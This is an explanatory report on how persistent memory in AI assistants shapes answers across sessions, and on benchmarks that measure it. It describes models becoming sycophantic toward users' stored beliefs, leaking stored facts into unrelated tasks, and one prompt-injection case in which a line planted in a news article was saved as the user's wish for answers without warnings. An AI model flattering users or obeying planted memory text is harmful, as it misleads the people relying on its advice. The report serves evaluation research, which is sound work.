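# Measuring alignment effects that appear only across many assistant sessions

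## How does an assistant carry anything from one conversation to the next?

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A session is one conversation with an assistant, from its first message to its last. Before April 2024, ChatGPT began every session with no record of the earlier ones. Its maker, OpenAI, then added a memory feature, and Anthropic and Google offer similar features in Claude and Gemini. Persistent memory is text about earlier sessions that the software stores and gives to the model in later ones.

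Persistent memory is designed to let an assistant's answer depend on something the user typed months before. It can also make the assistant less honest, or worse at serving the user's interests, in ways that no single conversation reveals.

### The weights stay fixed

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the very large set of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Chatting with a model, even telling it that it did a good job, does not change its weights, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which developers train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and deploy it. When they want a change, they train a new version and repeat the process. During a session, the system keeps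 a temporary cache of calculations about the text so far, but it discards the cache when the interaction ends (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, *From Recall to Forgetting*, 2026).

A model that answers a question in June has learned nothing from a conversation in March. If its answer reflects that conversation, something outside the weights carried the information over.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a set of tests for memory that does harm, write the arrangement down compactly. Let $M$ be the notes stored about a user, $q$ her new question and $\theta$ the model's weights. The software joins notes and question into one prompt, and the model draws its answer $y$ from that:

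$$p = [M \parallel q], \qquad y \sim f_\theta(\cdot \mid p)$$

Earlier sessions change $M$ but not $\theta$. They can also change $q$, because the person who types the question took part in those sessions.

Researchers are trying to move memory into the weights. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) describes a system that turns a user's sessions into a small add-on set of weights, and *Route to Remember* (2026) trains a user's facts into the model directly. The second experiment shows why text memory is still in use. The weight memory did well on recent facts, but it lost them as they aged and could not tell when a fact had never been recorded. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed models as largely static. Where memory is stored also matters for safety, because anyone can delete a bad note, but nobody knows how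 to reliably remove a bad lesson from a model's weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues.

### From a remark in March to an answer in June

A hypothetical user tells her assistant in March, after a bad week, that she has decided to quit her job, probably by the summer, if a friend's firm makes her an offer. In June she asks whether to lock her savings away for three years at a better interest rate. Four things have to happen for the first conversation to affect the second.

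To carry information into a later conversation, the assistant needs a saved note. The user can ask for one, or the software can write one unprompted during the conversation, at the end of it, or in a background job that rereads many chats. In this case the assistant saves "User has decided to quit her job" and leaves out the condition about the friend's firm. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of systems that keep state between tasks, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that a summary can omit the one date or detail that a later action needs and still score well on tests of recall. A product's defaults also affect what is saved. By default Claude does not store information about health, religion or politics, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. If she was leaving because of an illness, Claude could save the decision without the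 reason.

The software then has to store the note, which may remain even after the conversation it came from is deleted, both in ChatGPT (according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*) and in Claude. Suppose the friend's firm never makes the offer and she stays where she is. She has no particular reason to tell the assistant, so the note doesn't change.

When she opens a new session in June, the software must retrieve what to show the model. The simplest design, which Pulipaka and colleagues attribute to many deployed systems, includes everything. Other designs search for the notes that best match the question, and a note about losing a salary is a good match for a question about savings. But a note that matches well may still be false. Ding and colleagues describe how a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence simply because retrieval ranks it higher.

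Last, the model has to use the note. Without memory, it would probably compare interest rates and mention an emergency fund. With the note in its prompt, it advises her to keep the money within reach because her income is about to stop. That would be good advice if she were actually leaving her job.

A retrieved note is more text for the model to read, and the model may weigh it heavily or ignore it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) therefore tests separately whether a model recalls a stored preference and whether it acts on that preference.

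### The forms memory takes in current products

The oldest and simplest form of memory in ChatGPT is a list of saved facts. These are short statements, like Google's example for Gemini in *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*: "Remember that I don't own a car." According to OpenAI's 2026 announcement *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's first version of memory wrote notes only during the conversation and needed a strong cue, typically an explicit request to remember something. The notes also became outdated.

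A written profile replaces the list with a running description of the person. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads past chats and writes this description without being asked. The 2026 version also revises entries as time passes, so that a note about going to Singapore in July becomes a note about having gone. That fixes one kind of outdated entry, but it is less clear how it would help with the woman who changed her mind and told nobody, since no date marks the change. Claude's older memory was also a synthesis of past chats, refreshed every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced that short files, sorted by topic, would replace it. The assistant updates these files during the chat, and the user can edit them.

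Search over past chats fetches passages from the original conversations when they seem useful, without summarising them first. Claude shows each search as a step in the conversation, with links to the chats it drew on. ChatGPT searches a user's history only when that seems likely to improve the response, and OpenAI cautions that the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it.

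The last form consists of files that an agent writes for itself. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts each session fresh. According to Anthropic's documentation, it keeps notes on the user's role, corrections it has received, decisions about the project and where to find things. An index file called MEMORY.md lists these notes. The software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, at the start of every conversation, and the agent opens the longer files as needed. For developers who build their own agents, Anthropic's *Memory tool* automatically adds an instruction to view the memory directory before doing anything else. A model writes these notes and is their main reader, though the user can open them and may never do so.

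One product often uses several of these forms at once, which makes it harder to test. A researcher can copy a list of saved facts into a prompt and roughly reproduce what the model receives. A profile that a company's servers write overnight is harder to reproduce, and the summary that ChatGPT shows its users is incomplete. Pulipaka and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the model a ready-made set of notes, without specifying how a product would have written them.

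### What "an effect across sessions" can mean

The phrase covers three different things.

One stored note can change an answer, as in the savings question. If you remove the note and ask again, the assistant gives the generic answer, so anyone with access can trace the change to that single line of text.

Answers can also change as notes pile up. By June the assistant may hold thirty notes on this user, including that she finds her manager impossible, dislikes caveats, is excited about working for herself, and took last month's advice and was pleased with it. Each note is harmless, and removing any one might not noticeably change the answers. Together, though, the size and drift of the whole collection could make every answer more encouraging, even on questions unrelated to work. Whether this happens would have to be measured.

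The person can also change. Suppose that from March on she talks about the job more with the assistant and less with her sister. She gets used to thinking of herself as someone who is leaving. In March she asked whether she should quit, and by June she is asking how to word her resignation letter. The assistant may respond to any given message as it did on the first day, but it now receives different messages and writes different notes from them. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest how this could become a feedback loop. They found the most sycophantic answers where the questions touched on the user's identity, and remark that models which favour continuity with a user's beliefs over reality in effect create echo chambers.

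An alignment effect is a change in whether the assistant acts honestly, safely and in the user's interest, and this report covers those caused by earlier sessions. Much of what memory does is only personalisation. In OpenAI's demonstration, the assistant is asked for a Singapore itinerary. Without memory it gives a standard tourist plan, and with memory it gives one built around wildlife photography, quiet dinners and strong air conditioning. The plans are very different, but neither is dishonest or against the user's interest.

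A change caused by one or more notes counts as an alignment effect when it alters how honest, safe or useful to the user the assistant's answers are. The bad savings advice counts, though it is an ordinary failure that the assistant could have avoided by asking whether she was still leaving. A change in the user counts only when the assistant's conduct helped cause it, or when the new material she supplies makes later answers worse. Otherwise, she might, for example, rely on the assistant more because it is good, or quit because she was always going to. Changes in the user are still worth measuring, because harm to her would show up there first. The prediction that memory will eventually change an agent's values is a stronger claim than any of these.

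Two common failures are sycophancy and cross-domain leakage. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the cost of accuracy or good advice. For example, she asks in June whether this is a sensible year to give up a salary, and the assistant applauds the decision because its notes record that she has already made it. Cross-domain leakage is the use of a stored fact in a task where it does not belong. For example, she asks for a toast for her brother's wedding, and the draft includes a line about the courage to walk away from a bad employer.

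Leakage is hard to judge in the savings question. The note is about work and the question is about money, so the note crosses domains, but Pulipaka and colleagues do not treat that as leakage if the note is relevant to the answer. Any leakage score therefore depends on a person's or a model's judgement of what was relevant.

### Two terms from experiments with people

A randomised trial assigns participants to treatments by chance, for instance to an assistant with its memory on or off. If users chose for themselves, those who already trusted the assistant might be more likely to leave memory on, and a later gap in trust between the groups would be weak evidence that memory caused it.

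Effect size $d$ expresses how far apart two groups ended up, as the difference between their average scores divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of the scores:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

Suppose people with memory on rate their trust in the assistant at 6.4 out of 10 on average, people with memory off rate it at 6.0, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2. Then $d = 0.4/2 = 0.2$. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with memory on gives a higher rating than about 58% of people with memory off when $d$ is 0.2, and about 79% when $d$ is 0.8. With no effect, it would be 50%.

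## Why does a test that starts with an empty memory miss these effects?

The June answer about the savings account depends on the model, the notes and the question. $B(M, m, x)$ denotes the behaviour of model $M$ when it receives memory $m$ and question $x$. (Pulipaka and colleagues used $M$ for the notes in their formula, but from here on $M$ is the model and $m$ is the notes.) A model samples its answers, so the same three inputs can produce different text from one run to the next. $B$ is therefore a rate or an average over many runs, such as the share of answers that give sound advice.

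A stateless evaluation puts each question to the model with no memory of any earlier session. It reports only

$$B(M, \varnothing, x)$$

With an empty memory, the assistant answers the savings question by comparing interest rates and adding a reminder about an emergency fund. A grader would rightly pass this answer, but the woman never receives it.

### What stateless tests are good for

Tests that start with an empty memory take less effort to run. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) ran the same nine benchmarks on seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems, both through the API, which lets other software call a model directly, and through the chat websites that ordinary people use. They sent the websites at most 150 queries every three hours, and they cut six of the benchmarks from 28,659 questions to 858 to make repeated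 runs feasible. Results were also more repeatable through the API, where two runs on the same question got the same verdict, right or wrong, 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% on the websites.

Starting with an empty memory also makes scores comparable. If every model gets the same questions and no notes, differences between users' histories cannot explain a difference in score. Nobody has to share private notes either. Every study of memory also needs the model's answers without notes, as a baseline for measuring what the notes changed.

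Starting with an empty memory keeps $m$ constant, but a test still may not be repeatable, because only the company can keep $M$ constant. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested the same OpenAI endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had reversed.

### What the empty slot leaves out

Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026), in *AMemGym*, describe an assistant as something that takes in a message and its current memory, and returns an answer and an updated memory. With $x_t$ for the question in session $t$ and $y_t$ for the answer:

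$$(x_t, m_t) \xrightarrow{\;M\;} (y_t, m_{t+1})$$

The user also links one session to the next, because what she asks in session $t+1$ depends partly on $y_t$. A stateless test removes both links by emptying $m$ before every question and taking every $x$ from a prewritten list.

So the test doesn't measure how real notes affect an answer, and real notes can be quite personal. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 volunteers. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember something, and 52% contained psychological information about the person. One entry records a user's fear of failure, "particularly related to making major career decisions". If that entry appeared above the savings question, a model might urge caution, soften bad news, or ignore the entry, and $B(M, \varnothing, x)$ would be the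 same in every case.

A test with an empty memory also never runs the step that writes $m$. In the example, most of the damage happened in that step, in March, when "she will quit if the friend's firm makes an offer" became "User has decided to quit her job". *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reproduces an unedited case of nearly the same mistake, in which the memory software turned a woman's plans for an academy into the statement that she "is actively building" it. In a related experiment, replacing correct notes with distorted ones raised the failure rate on later questions by 84 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model.

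Conditions and hedges are especially easy to lose. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) suggests this is because developers tune memory software for short notes and good retrieval, and words like "reportedly" can be dropped without hurting either. It cites Kwon's count, in which 55% of notes from conversational hearsay no longer showed how well supported the claim was, against 7% of notes from business email. Assistant sessions are presumably closer to casual conversation than to business email.

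Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, let five models write their own notes and tested how those notes affected later answers. In one session a user asks for help with something ordinary, such as organising a garage, and mentions getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. Four of the models recorded this in at least 99% of runs, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 78%, turning a passing remark into a general trait. In a later session, on unrelated questions about matters like safety and money, four of the five left out a critical piece of information 5 to 14 percentage points more often than they did with neutral notes, usually without any sign that something was missing. Part of that gap comes from having had an earlier chat at all, though. Compared with the same chat without the remark, only DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a clear increase, of 8 points.

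Another of Cahyono's results shows that clean scores can also rank models in the wrong order. With only neutral facts in memory, DeepSeek V4 Pro left out something critical in 7% of answers and GLM-5.3 Flash in 9%. Cahyono then had each model summarise a news article containing one extra line addressed to AI assistants. In every run, DeepSeek saved that line as the user's own wish for short answers without warnings, and 84% of its later answers lacked something critical, compared with 34% of GLM's.

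An assistant's notes also change and accumulate over months of use. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares agents with and without memory as they work through a long stream of emails, and the agents without memory consistently give fewer unsafe responses. A test that starts with an empty memory puts the assistant in the same state whenever it is run, so the test score cannot rise or fall with use.

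A test that starts with an empty memory also misses how the user responds to earlier sessions. For example, a user may ask in March whether she should quit her job, and by June ask how to word her resignation letter. A tester who asks the model "Should I quit my job?" in both months may get the same balanced answer twice, even though the user is no longer asking that question by June.

### The same prompts from logged-in accounts

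In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) compared the answers that logged-in users receive with the answers the same models give through the API with no history. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, who each pasted 13 prompts into separate new chats and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers then sent the same prompts to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash through the API. Nine prompts each asked for five recommendations, on topics such as films, haircuts, credit cards and college majors. Two were multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, and two came from ETHICS, which asks whether an action is acceptable.

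When asked which companies the user might like, the stateless models named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%. In the logged-in accounts, those figures were 35% and 37%. Answers varied more across accounts than across API calls on all nine recommendation prompts, by all three measures of spread the researchers used. On one MMLU question, different accounts gave all four answer choices.

Some of these effects may be memory working as intended. Different people should get different answers about which companies they might like, and none of those answers is dishonest or unsafe. The MMLU result is more troubling, because the right answer to a medical exam question does not depend on who asks. But Wang, Ho and Koyejo chose those questions because the models' answers already varied without any memory, so the result shows what can happen on such questions, not how often it happens.

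The researchers also ran 514 MMLU questions with ten simulated users, giving the model either an invented profile or a stranger's old chat to read first. Scores changed by about 3.7 points, the gap between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with the simulated users than in any stateless run. This experiment isolates the effect of extra text in the prompt better than the survey does, but it is less realistic.

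The survey has weaknesses that matter here. Of the 1,606 people who started it, 800 finished, and some of those who left did not want to create or log in to a chatbot account. The researchers could check 32 conversations through shared links, and 4 of those contained earlier turns, which the instructions did not allow. The survey also told ChatGPT users to make sure memory was on, and invited them to fill in their custom instructions first if they had been meaning to. That probably made some accounts more personalised than they would have been.

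A larger problem is that a logged-in account differs from an API call in more than its memory. Wang, Baumann and colleagues switched off memory and chat history and opened a fresh browser for every trial, but accuracy was still 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. On a sycophancy test built from forum posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28 points worse on the website. Adding copies of the companies' hidden instructions that circulate online barely changed the accuracy gap.

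So the 2025 gap combines the effect of memory with the effects of everything else the companies add to the model. Nobody can tell from these data how much of the gap is due to memory. That would require testing the same accounts on the same website with memory on and then off.

### Judging an answer without knowing whom it is for

A stateless test also leaves out the user when somebody grades the answer. Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues studied this step on its own in *Safe for Whom?*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions that anyone might type about health and money. Professionals from those fields wrote profiles of hypothetical clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A language model then graded the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile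 and once with one.

The paper's sample answer to a question about how to get in shape for a big event recommends a moderate calorie deficit. That is fine for a healthy 27-year-old runner but risky for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, which the scale labels safe. They scored between 5 and 6 for low-vulnerability clients, but the same answers scored about 3, or somewhat unsafe, for high-vulnerability clients across all three models and both fields.

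A second study added one, three or five facts about the client to the question to see whether the models would do better. Scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to nearly 4, still roughly a point below what a grader without the profile would give. Scores did not differ significantly between facts that users said they would mention and facts that professionals thought relevant.

Nobody checked the grader against human experts, and the researchers caution against reading much into the exact numbers. They did not test memory features, but a saved note is another way to put facts about the user into the prompt, so their result is a reason to doubt that accurate notes alone would make advice safe for the people most at risk.

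In the savings example, a grader that sees only the assistant's notes would read that the user has decided to quit, and would give full marks to the advice to keep her money within reach. It would mark that advice down only if it knew that she is actually staying. A test therefore needs a record of what is true about the user, separate from the assistant's memory file.

### Pasting a memory into the prompt

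A tester can try to solve this by writing a plausible memory, pasting it above the question and measuring $B(M, m, x)$ directly. The benchmark of Pulipaka and colleagues supplies notes in this way, as do others that compare answers with and without memory. This is enough when one stored note changes one answer. For example, with "User has decided to quit her job" in memory, the model tells her to keep her savings accessible, and without that line the advice changes back. The tester can measure that effect without reproducing what happened between March and June.

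Pasting in notes works less well when the effect comes from many notes together, because notes that a tester invents will not have the slant that the assistant's own behavior gave the real ones. For example, one of the woman's notes says that she took last month's advice and was pleased, and that note exists only because of what the assistant told her last month.

Cheng and colleagues scored ten ways of handling memory twice, once on conversations that each had held with a simulated user and once on conversations that GPT-4.1 had held. Nine of the ten changed rank, by up to three places. Eight models without memory software mostly kept their order, although Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell two places. Many of the ten had close scores, so some reordering is unsurprising. The test also measured whether the assistant kept track of facts about the user, not whether it flattered them. Conversations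 borrowed from another model look adequate for comparing models without memory software, but doubtful for testing a product's memory software.

A tester could instead paste in real memories saved from one account at several dates, which would catch a gradual drift. But someone has to hold all those conversations first, so this isn't a quick fix for a stateless test.

Pasting notes into the test does not help detect a change in the user. Pulipaka and colleagues tried conversations of three to five user turns, but the last turn was always the benchmark's own question reworded, whereas a real user's questions change over time. If the assistant is given a user's real notes and the question she really asked in June, it drafts a courteous resignation letter that any grader would pass. The test misses how she came to ask for the letter, because no single answer contains that.

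### Testing the history

A grader can recognise a hateful answer by reading it, but nobody can tell by reading an encouraging answer whether it made a user surer about resigning or less likely to call her sister. A manipulative sentence may not influence anyone, and a mild reassurance may matter by its fortieth repetition. This is the main argument for interactive evaluation, in which the tester studies an exchange as it develops, with a person or a simulated user on the other side.

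This takes more work than writing a list of prompts. The tester has to describe how a property of the model affects its behavior and how that behavior changes the user, then measure both ends of this causal path. In the job example, the path might be that the assistant rarely raises objections, so the woman hears fewer of them and becomes more confident than her situation warrants. The tester would then record how often the assistant objects, how confident the woman is, and how many other people she has talked to. The tester would also have to do this for different kinds of users, because the same repeated encouragement could steady one person and mislead another.

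Such exchanges are hard to obtain. Real chat logs are plentiful, but companies hold them, and a log alone cannot show what caused a change. Controlled studies with people can show causes, but they cost much more and risk exposing participants to the harm under study. Simulated users avoid that risk, but their distress is only text. Once a study with people has linked a pattern in the assistant's behavior to a harm, testers can return to cheap fixed prompts to look for that pattern.

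*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) makes a similar argument from social media, where a platform can check every post for threats and falsehoods and pass them all while its feed shows one user only a narrow range of opinion. The paper cites research in which people who got approval for expressing moral outrage online expressed more of it later, and a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better mood for some and worse mood for others. Its main point is that finding no unacceptable answer in a sample does not show that a system is safe for sustained use. In April 2025, for example, a GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's tests and then flattered users. The same limit applies to a long test conversation if the grader labels only the last answer.

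Kirgis and colleagues give a small example of what such a label would hide. In 20-turn conversations on the chat website, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred a troubled simulated user to outside help at similar rates overall but at different points, with ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaking at the fourth turn. Whether a referral comes at turn four or turn eighteen may matter a good deal to someone who is getting worse.

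Li and colleagues propose testing with different histories, varying how often a theme repeats, the order in which the user discloses things, the pauses between sessions, and the memory settings. A tester could run the woman's spring conversations twice, with the friend's firm coming up in the first conversation in one run and in the tenth in the other, and check whether the assistant ever asks if the offer came through. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy with social media suggests mechanisms to look for but gives no estimate of how large the effects are. They also note that someone who grows more confident through using an assistant may be better off, so a tester has to state in advance which change would count as harm.

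The main objection to this testing is that it is expensive and delays useful products. Li and colleagues propose matching the evidence to what the product offers, so that a tool for one bounded task needs far less testing than a persistent personal adviser. But a general assistant can do both jobs. The same assistant formats the woman's spreadsheet and advises her on resigning, and with memory on, it carries notes from one job to the other. Under Li and colleagues' rule, it should be tested as a persistent personal adviser.

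## What changes when the same question is asked with and without a memory?

To learn whether the note "User has decided to quit her job" changed the savings advice, a tester can put the question to the same model twice, once with the note and once with an empty memory. This is the paired design. With $B$ again standing for behaviour, the effect of the memory is

$$\Delta(x) = B(M, m, x) - B(M, \varnothing, x)$$

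The second term is the no-memory baseline. Both runs use the same model and question, so a model that flatters everybody does so in both, and $\Delta$ measures only the extra flattery with memory. Studies average $\Delta$ over hundreds of questions.

An average can hide a lot, though. If the notes spoil ten right answers and repair ten wrong ones, accuracy stays where it was, although memory changed twenty answers. Some studies therefore count flips. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, look only at questions that the model gets right with no memory. They then count how often the notes push it to the particular wrong answer that the user once favoured. With $y^0$ for the answer without memory, $\hat{y}$ for the correct answer and $y^*$ for the user's mistaken one, their sycophancy rate is

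$$S = P(y = y^* \mid y^0 = \hat{y})$$

This leaves out questions the model would have got wrong anyway, and errors that have nothing to do with the user's view.

*MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of score on questions whose notes were accurate and relevant. Accuracy was 96.0% without the notes and 77.3% with them. Of the answers that had been right, 19.4% turned wrong, and all of those changed to the answer the note favoured. If the extra text had merely distracted the model, some of them should have changed to other wrong answers, at least on questions with more than two options. The test was probably small, because the percentages are exactly what 25 questions from each of three benchmarks would give. In that case, 14 answers changed from right to wrong.

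### Ruling out the other things that change

Adding notes gives the model facts, but it also makes the prompt longer and often adds a line telling the model to use what it knows about the user. Either of these changes could affect the answer.

One control is an irrelevant memory, such as somebody else's notes or notes on another subject. If answers change just as much with an irrelevant memory, the content of the user's own notes is not the cause. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) applies this control to an agent that does tasks on websites. With no memory, the agent (Qwen3.5-9B) succeeded 30.7% of the time. A memory from a different kind of task on the same site raised that by 1.3 percentage points, so extra text alone evidently did not hurt this agent's performance. A conflicting memory lowered the success rate by 9.1 points from the no-memory baseline.

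Another control gives the model the full chat history in place of the stored summary. With $h$ for the transcript, the effect splits in two:

$$B(M, m, x) - B(M, \varnothing, x) = \underbrace{[B(M, m, x) - B(M, h, x)]}_{\text{memory software}} + \underbrace{[B(M, h, x) - B(M, \varnothing, x)]}_{\text{earlier conversation}}$$

In the savings example, the transcript still includes the words "if a friend's firm makes her an offer". A model that read it might give sound advice, and the whole error would then be in the first bracket, because the software dropped the condition. *MemTrapBench* (2026) is one of several benchmarks that test commercial or academic memory systems alongside both an empty memory and the full history.

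For some failures, the no-memory baseline is nearly perfect by construction. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini questions unrelated to the user's past and scored how well it kept personal details out of the answers. It got 99.9 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 78 with four memory systems. A model can't bring up what it has never seen, so the differences between the memory systems are more informative than the 99.9. Plain search over past text scored best, and the two systems that build a structured picture of the user scored worst, probably because all four systems fetched notes even when nothing stored was relevant.

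### Notes built to cause trouble

Pulipaka and colleagues ran the largest paired test by number of models, with 18 models on 500 cases. Each case is a question plus a set of 4 to 16 notes. In 200 cases, the notes come from a different part of life than the question and should stay out of the answer. In another 200, they record a belief or identity that should not sway a factual reply. In the last 100, the notes help answer the question, so a model cannot score well by ignoring its memory.

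A grading model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for inappropriate influence, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure. The median model failed 53% of the leakage cases and 97.8% of the sycophancy cases. GPT-5.2 did best on both, failing 4% and 59%. A reasoning version of Qwen3 did worst on leakage, failing 91%, and three models failed every sycophancy case.

These numbers depend heavily on the scoring rule, which gave each model three tries at a case and failed it if any answer was bad. Going by the researchers' published model-by-model rates, the median on a single try falls to 28% for leakage and about 87% for sycophancy. A user who asks once faces a risk closer to these lower rates, while someone who asks about her savings every week faces a risk closer to the higher ones.

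The cases were also chosen to be hard. A model wrote candidate sets of notes and questions, three target models answered them, and a search procedure kept developing the candidates that produced the worst answers. The researchers then tested the resulting cases on three other models, dropped those that only weak models failed, and had people check that the rest were plausible. This is a sensible way to find failures, but 53% and 97.8% describe the most troublesome cases the search could find, not the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong.

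Two control experiments support the claim that the notes cause the failures. When the researchers shuffled notes between cases in a subsample of 50, sycophancy failures fell from 59–100%, depending on the model, to 6–42%. Leakage fell from as much as 59.5% to at most 20%. When they removed the notes altogether for five models, sycophancy failures dropped to about 30%.

The remaining 30% is odd, since a model with no notes has no stored belief to defer to. Part of it is probably ordinary agreeableness. But the grading model was still given the notes in this condition, so it could mark an answer as deferring to a belief that the answering model never received. A fairer baseline would hide the notes from the grader too, though the grader then couldn't tell which belief the answer might be deferring to. The sycophancy grader matched human pass/fail labels 78% of the time.

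The 100 helpful cases matter because a model can rarely leak and still use its memory badly. GPT-4o leaked in only 13% of cases but failed to use a helpful note properly in 53%. Gemini 3 Pro failed in only 4% of the helpful cases but was sycophantic in every sycophancy case. Filtering has the same trade-off. When the researchers passed on only notes that closely matched the question, average leakage fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the assistant was left with almost no memory, and failures on the helpful cases rose from 20% to 97%.

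### What the memory software adds

That test uses ready-made notes. To find out what real memory software does, Bensal and colleagues built MIST, a benchmark that starts with a conversation instead. For each of 398 science and medicine questions and 200 moral dilemmas, a language model invented a plausible mistake that a user might make. Two models then acted out a short chat in which the user asserts the mistake and the assistant politely corrects it. Afterwards, the model under test answered the original question with no context, with the full chat, or with whatever one of three commercial memory products (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) had stored from the chat.

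This table gives the share of right answers on the moral dilemmas that switched to the user's mistaken view.

| Model | Full chat history | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

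The rates changed much less on science questions. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.5% with the full chat to between 2.8% and 4.3% with the memory products, and the highest rate for any model was 14.4%. Models are presumably less likely to abandon an answer they can work out. The dilemmas have only two options, and their right answers rest on a consensus among crowd workers, so a model has less reason to keep its answer.

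In a separate run with only GPT-5.2, 1.0% of right answers to the dilemmas flipped with no context, a rough estimate of how often a repeat run goes wrong by chance. The rate was 5.7% with the chat and 41.2% with Mem0. By the formula above, 4.7 points of the 40.2-point rise come from having had the conversation and 35.5 from what Mem0 did with it. Mem0 added an average of only 1.3 notes and 47 tokens (the word-pieces that a model reads).

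The researchers blame the step that writes the notes, because it keeps the user's claim and drops the correction. To check, they varied the acted-out chats. When the assistant endorsed the mistake instead of correcting it, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 6.1% to 15.5% with the full chat but only from 41.0% to 43.7% with Mem0, apparently because Mem0's notes came out much the same whatever the assistant had said. When the user admitted the mistake before the chat ended, the Mem0 rate fell to 6.9%. When the user had been right all along, Mem0's notes corrected 86.7% of the wrong answers on the dilemmas, though GPT-5.2 had got only about ten of them wrong to begin with. With the notes, the model seems to move towards whatever the user last maintained, true or false.

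The wording that introduces the notes also affects the flip rate. With the same chat transcript, the flip rate on the dilemmas was 12.6% under a minimal prompt and 21.4% under the prompt that introduces text as the user's memories. So a tester who pastes in a realistic memory can still get the wrong rate by introducing it differently from the product.

Memory can be stored in ways that cause less sycophancy. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with a prose summary of about the same length that kept both speakers' positions, the sycophancy rate on the dilemmas fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and the score on a separate factual recall test rose from 73.6% to 75.7%. They doubt that simple summaries would work well over long histories, because their method doesn't reconcile old summaries with new ones.

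An earlier workshop abstract for *Recalling Too Well* also covers creative writing, which has no right answer. With the memory products, 87–91% of outputs followed an irrelevant preference that the user had once stated, compared with 47–55% when the model had the chat history. This looks more like misplaced use of a memory, as in the wedding toast that mentions a bad employer, than like flattery.

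Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, reach a different verdict on the software. Their benchmark has five tasks, which they ran on two models (Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) with seven memory systems:

- answering a factual question when a note is no evidence either way, as when the user merely likes a city and the question is which city is the capital
- setting aside a preference that does not apply, such as a taste for concise writing when the task is a detailed team report
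- following evidence over a note, for example when the user's favourite laptop has worse specifications than another
- choosing the current preference after the user has changed it
- using a valid preference in a recommendation

On the factual questions, which have a no-memory baseline, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the answer favoured by the memory 18.7% of the time with no memory, 32.7% with the full dialogue and 32.5% with Mem0. Here the earlier conversation accounts for the entire rise, with no further increase from Mem0's processing. Other memory systems did worse than the full dialogue, with rates up to 42.7%, but most of the increase over the baseline was already present with the full dialogue.

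The two benchmarks probably give different results because their transcripts differ. In MIST the assistant argues with the user, so the transcript includes its objections, and a note that omits them does harm. In MemSyco-Bench the misleading remarks appear as ordinary traces of habit and familiarity, and the transcript probably contains little to contradict them. If so, how much blame the software deserves depends on whether the assistant objected at the time. An assistant that let the woman's remark about quitting pass in March would leave a transcript nearly as misleading as the note.

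For the other four tasks, Xiang and colleagues compare the memory systems with the full dialogue and find that the memory systems sometimes do better and sometimes worse. On the conflict between note and evidence, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 59.7% of the time with the full dialogue, 84.3% with a plain search over past text, and 0.7% with Supermemory. Supermemory may have done so badly because it failed to retrieve the evidence, as it almost always did in tests with Qwen3-8B. On changed preferences, DeepSeek followed the outdated preference in 16.3% of cases with the full dialogue and 41.4% with Mem0, even though these users had announced the change. Better search would fix only some of these errors, since in three systems examined with Qwen3-8B, 61–62% of errors came after the software had found the right memory.

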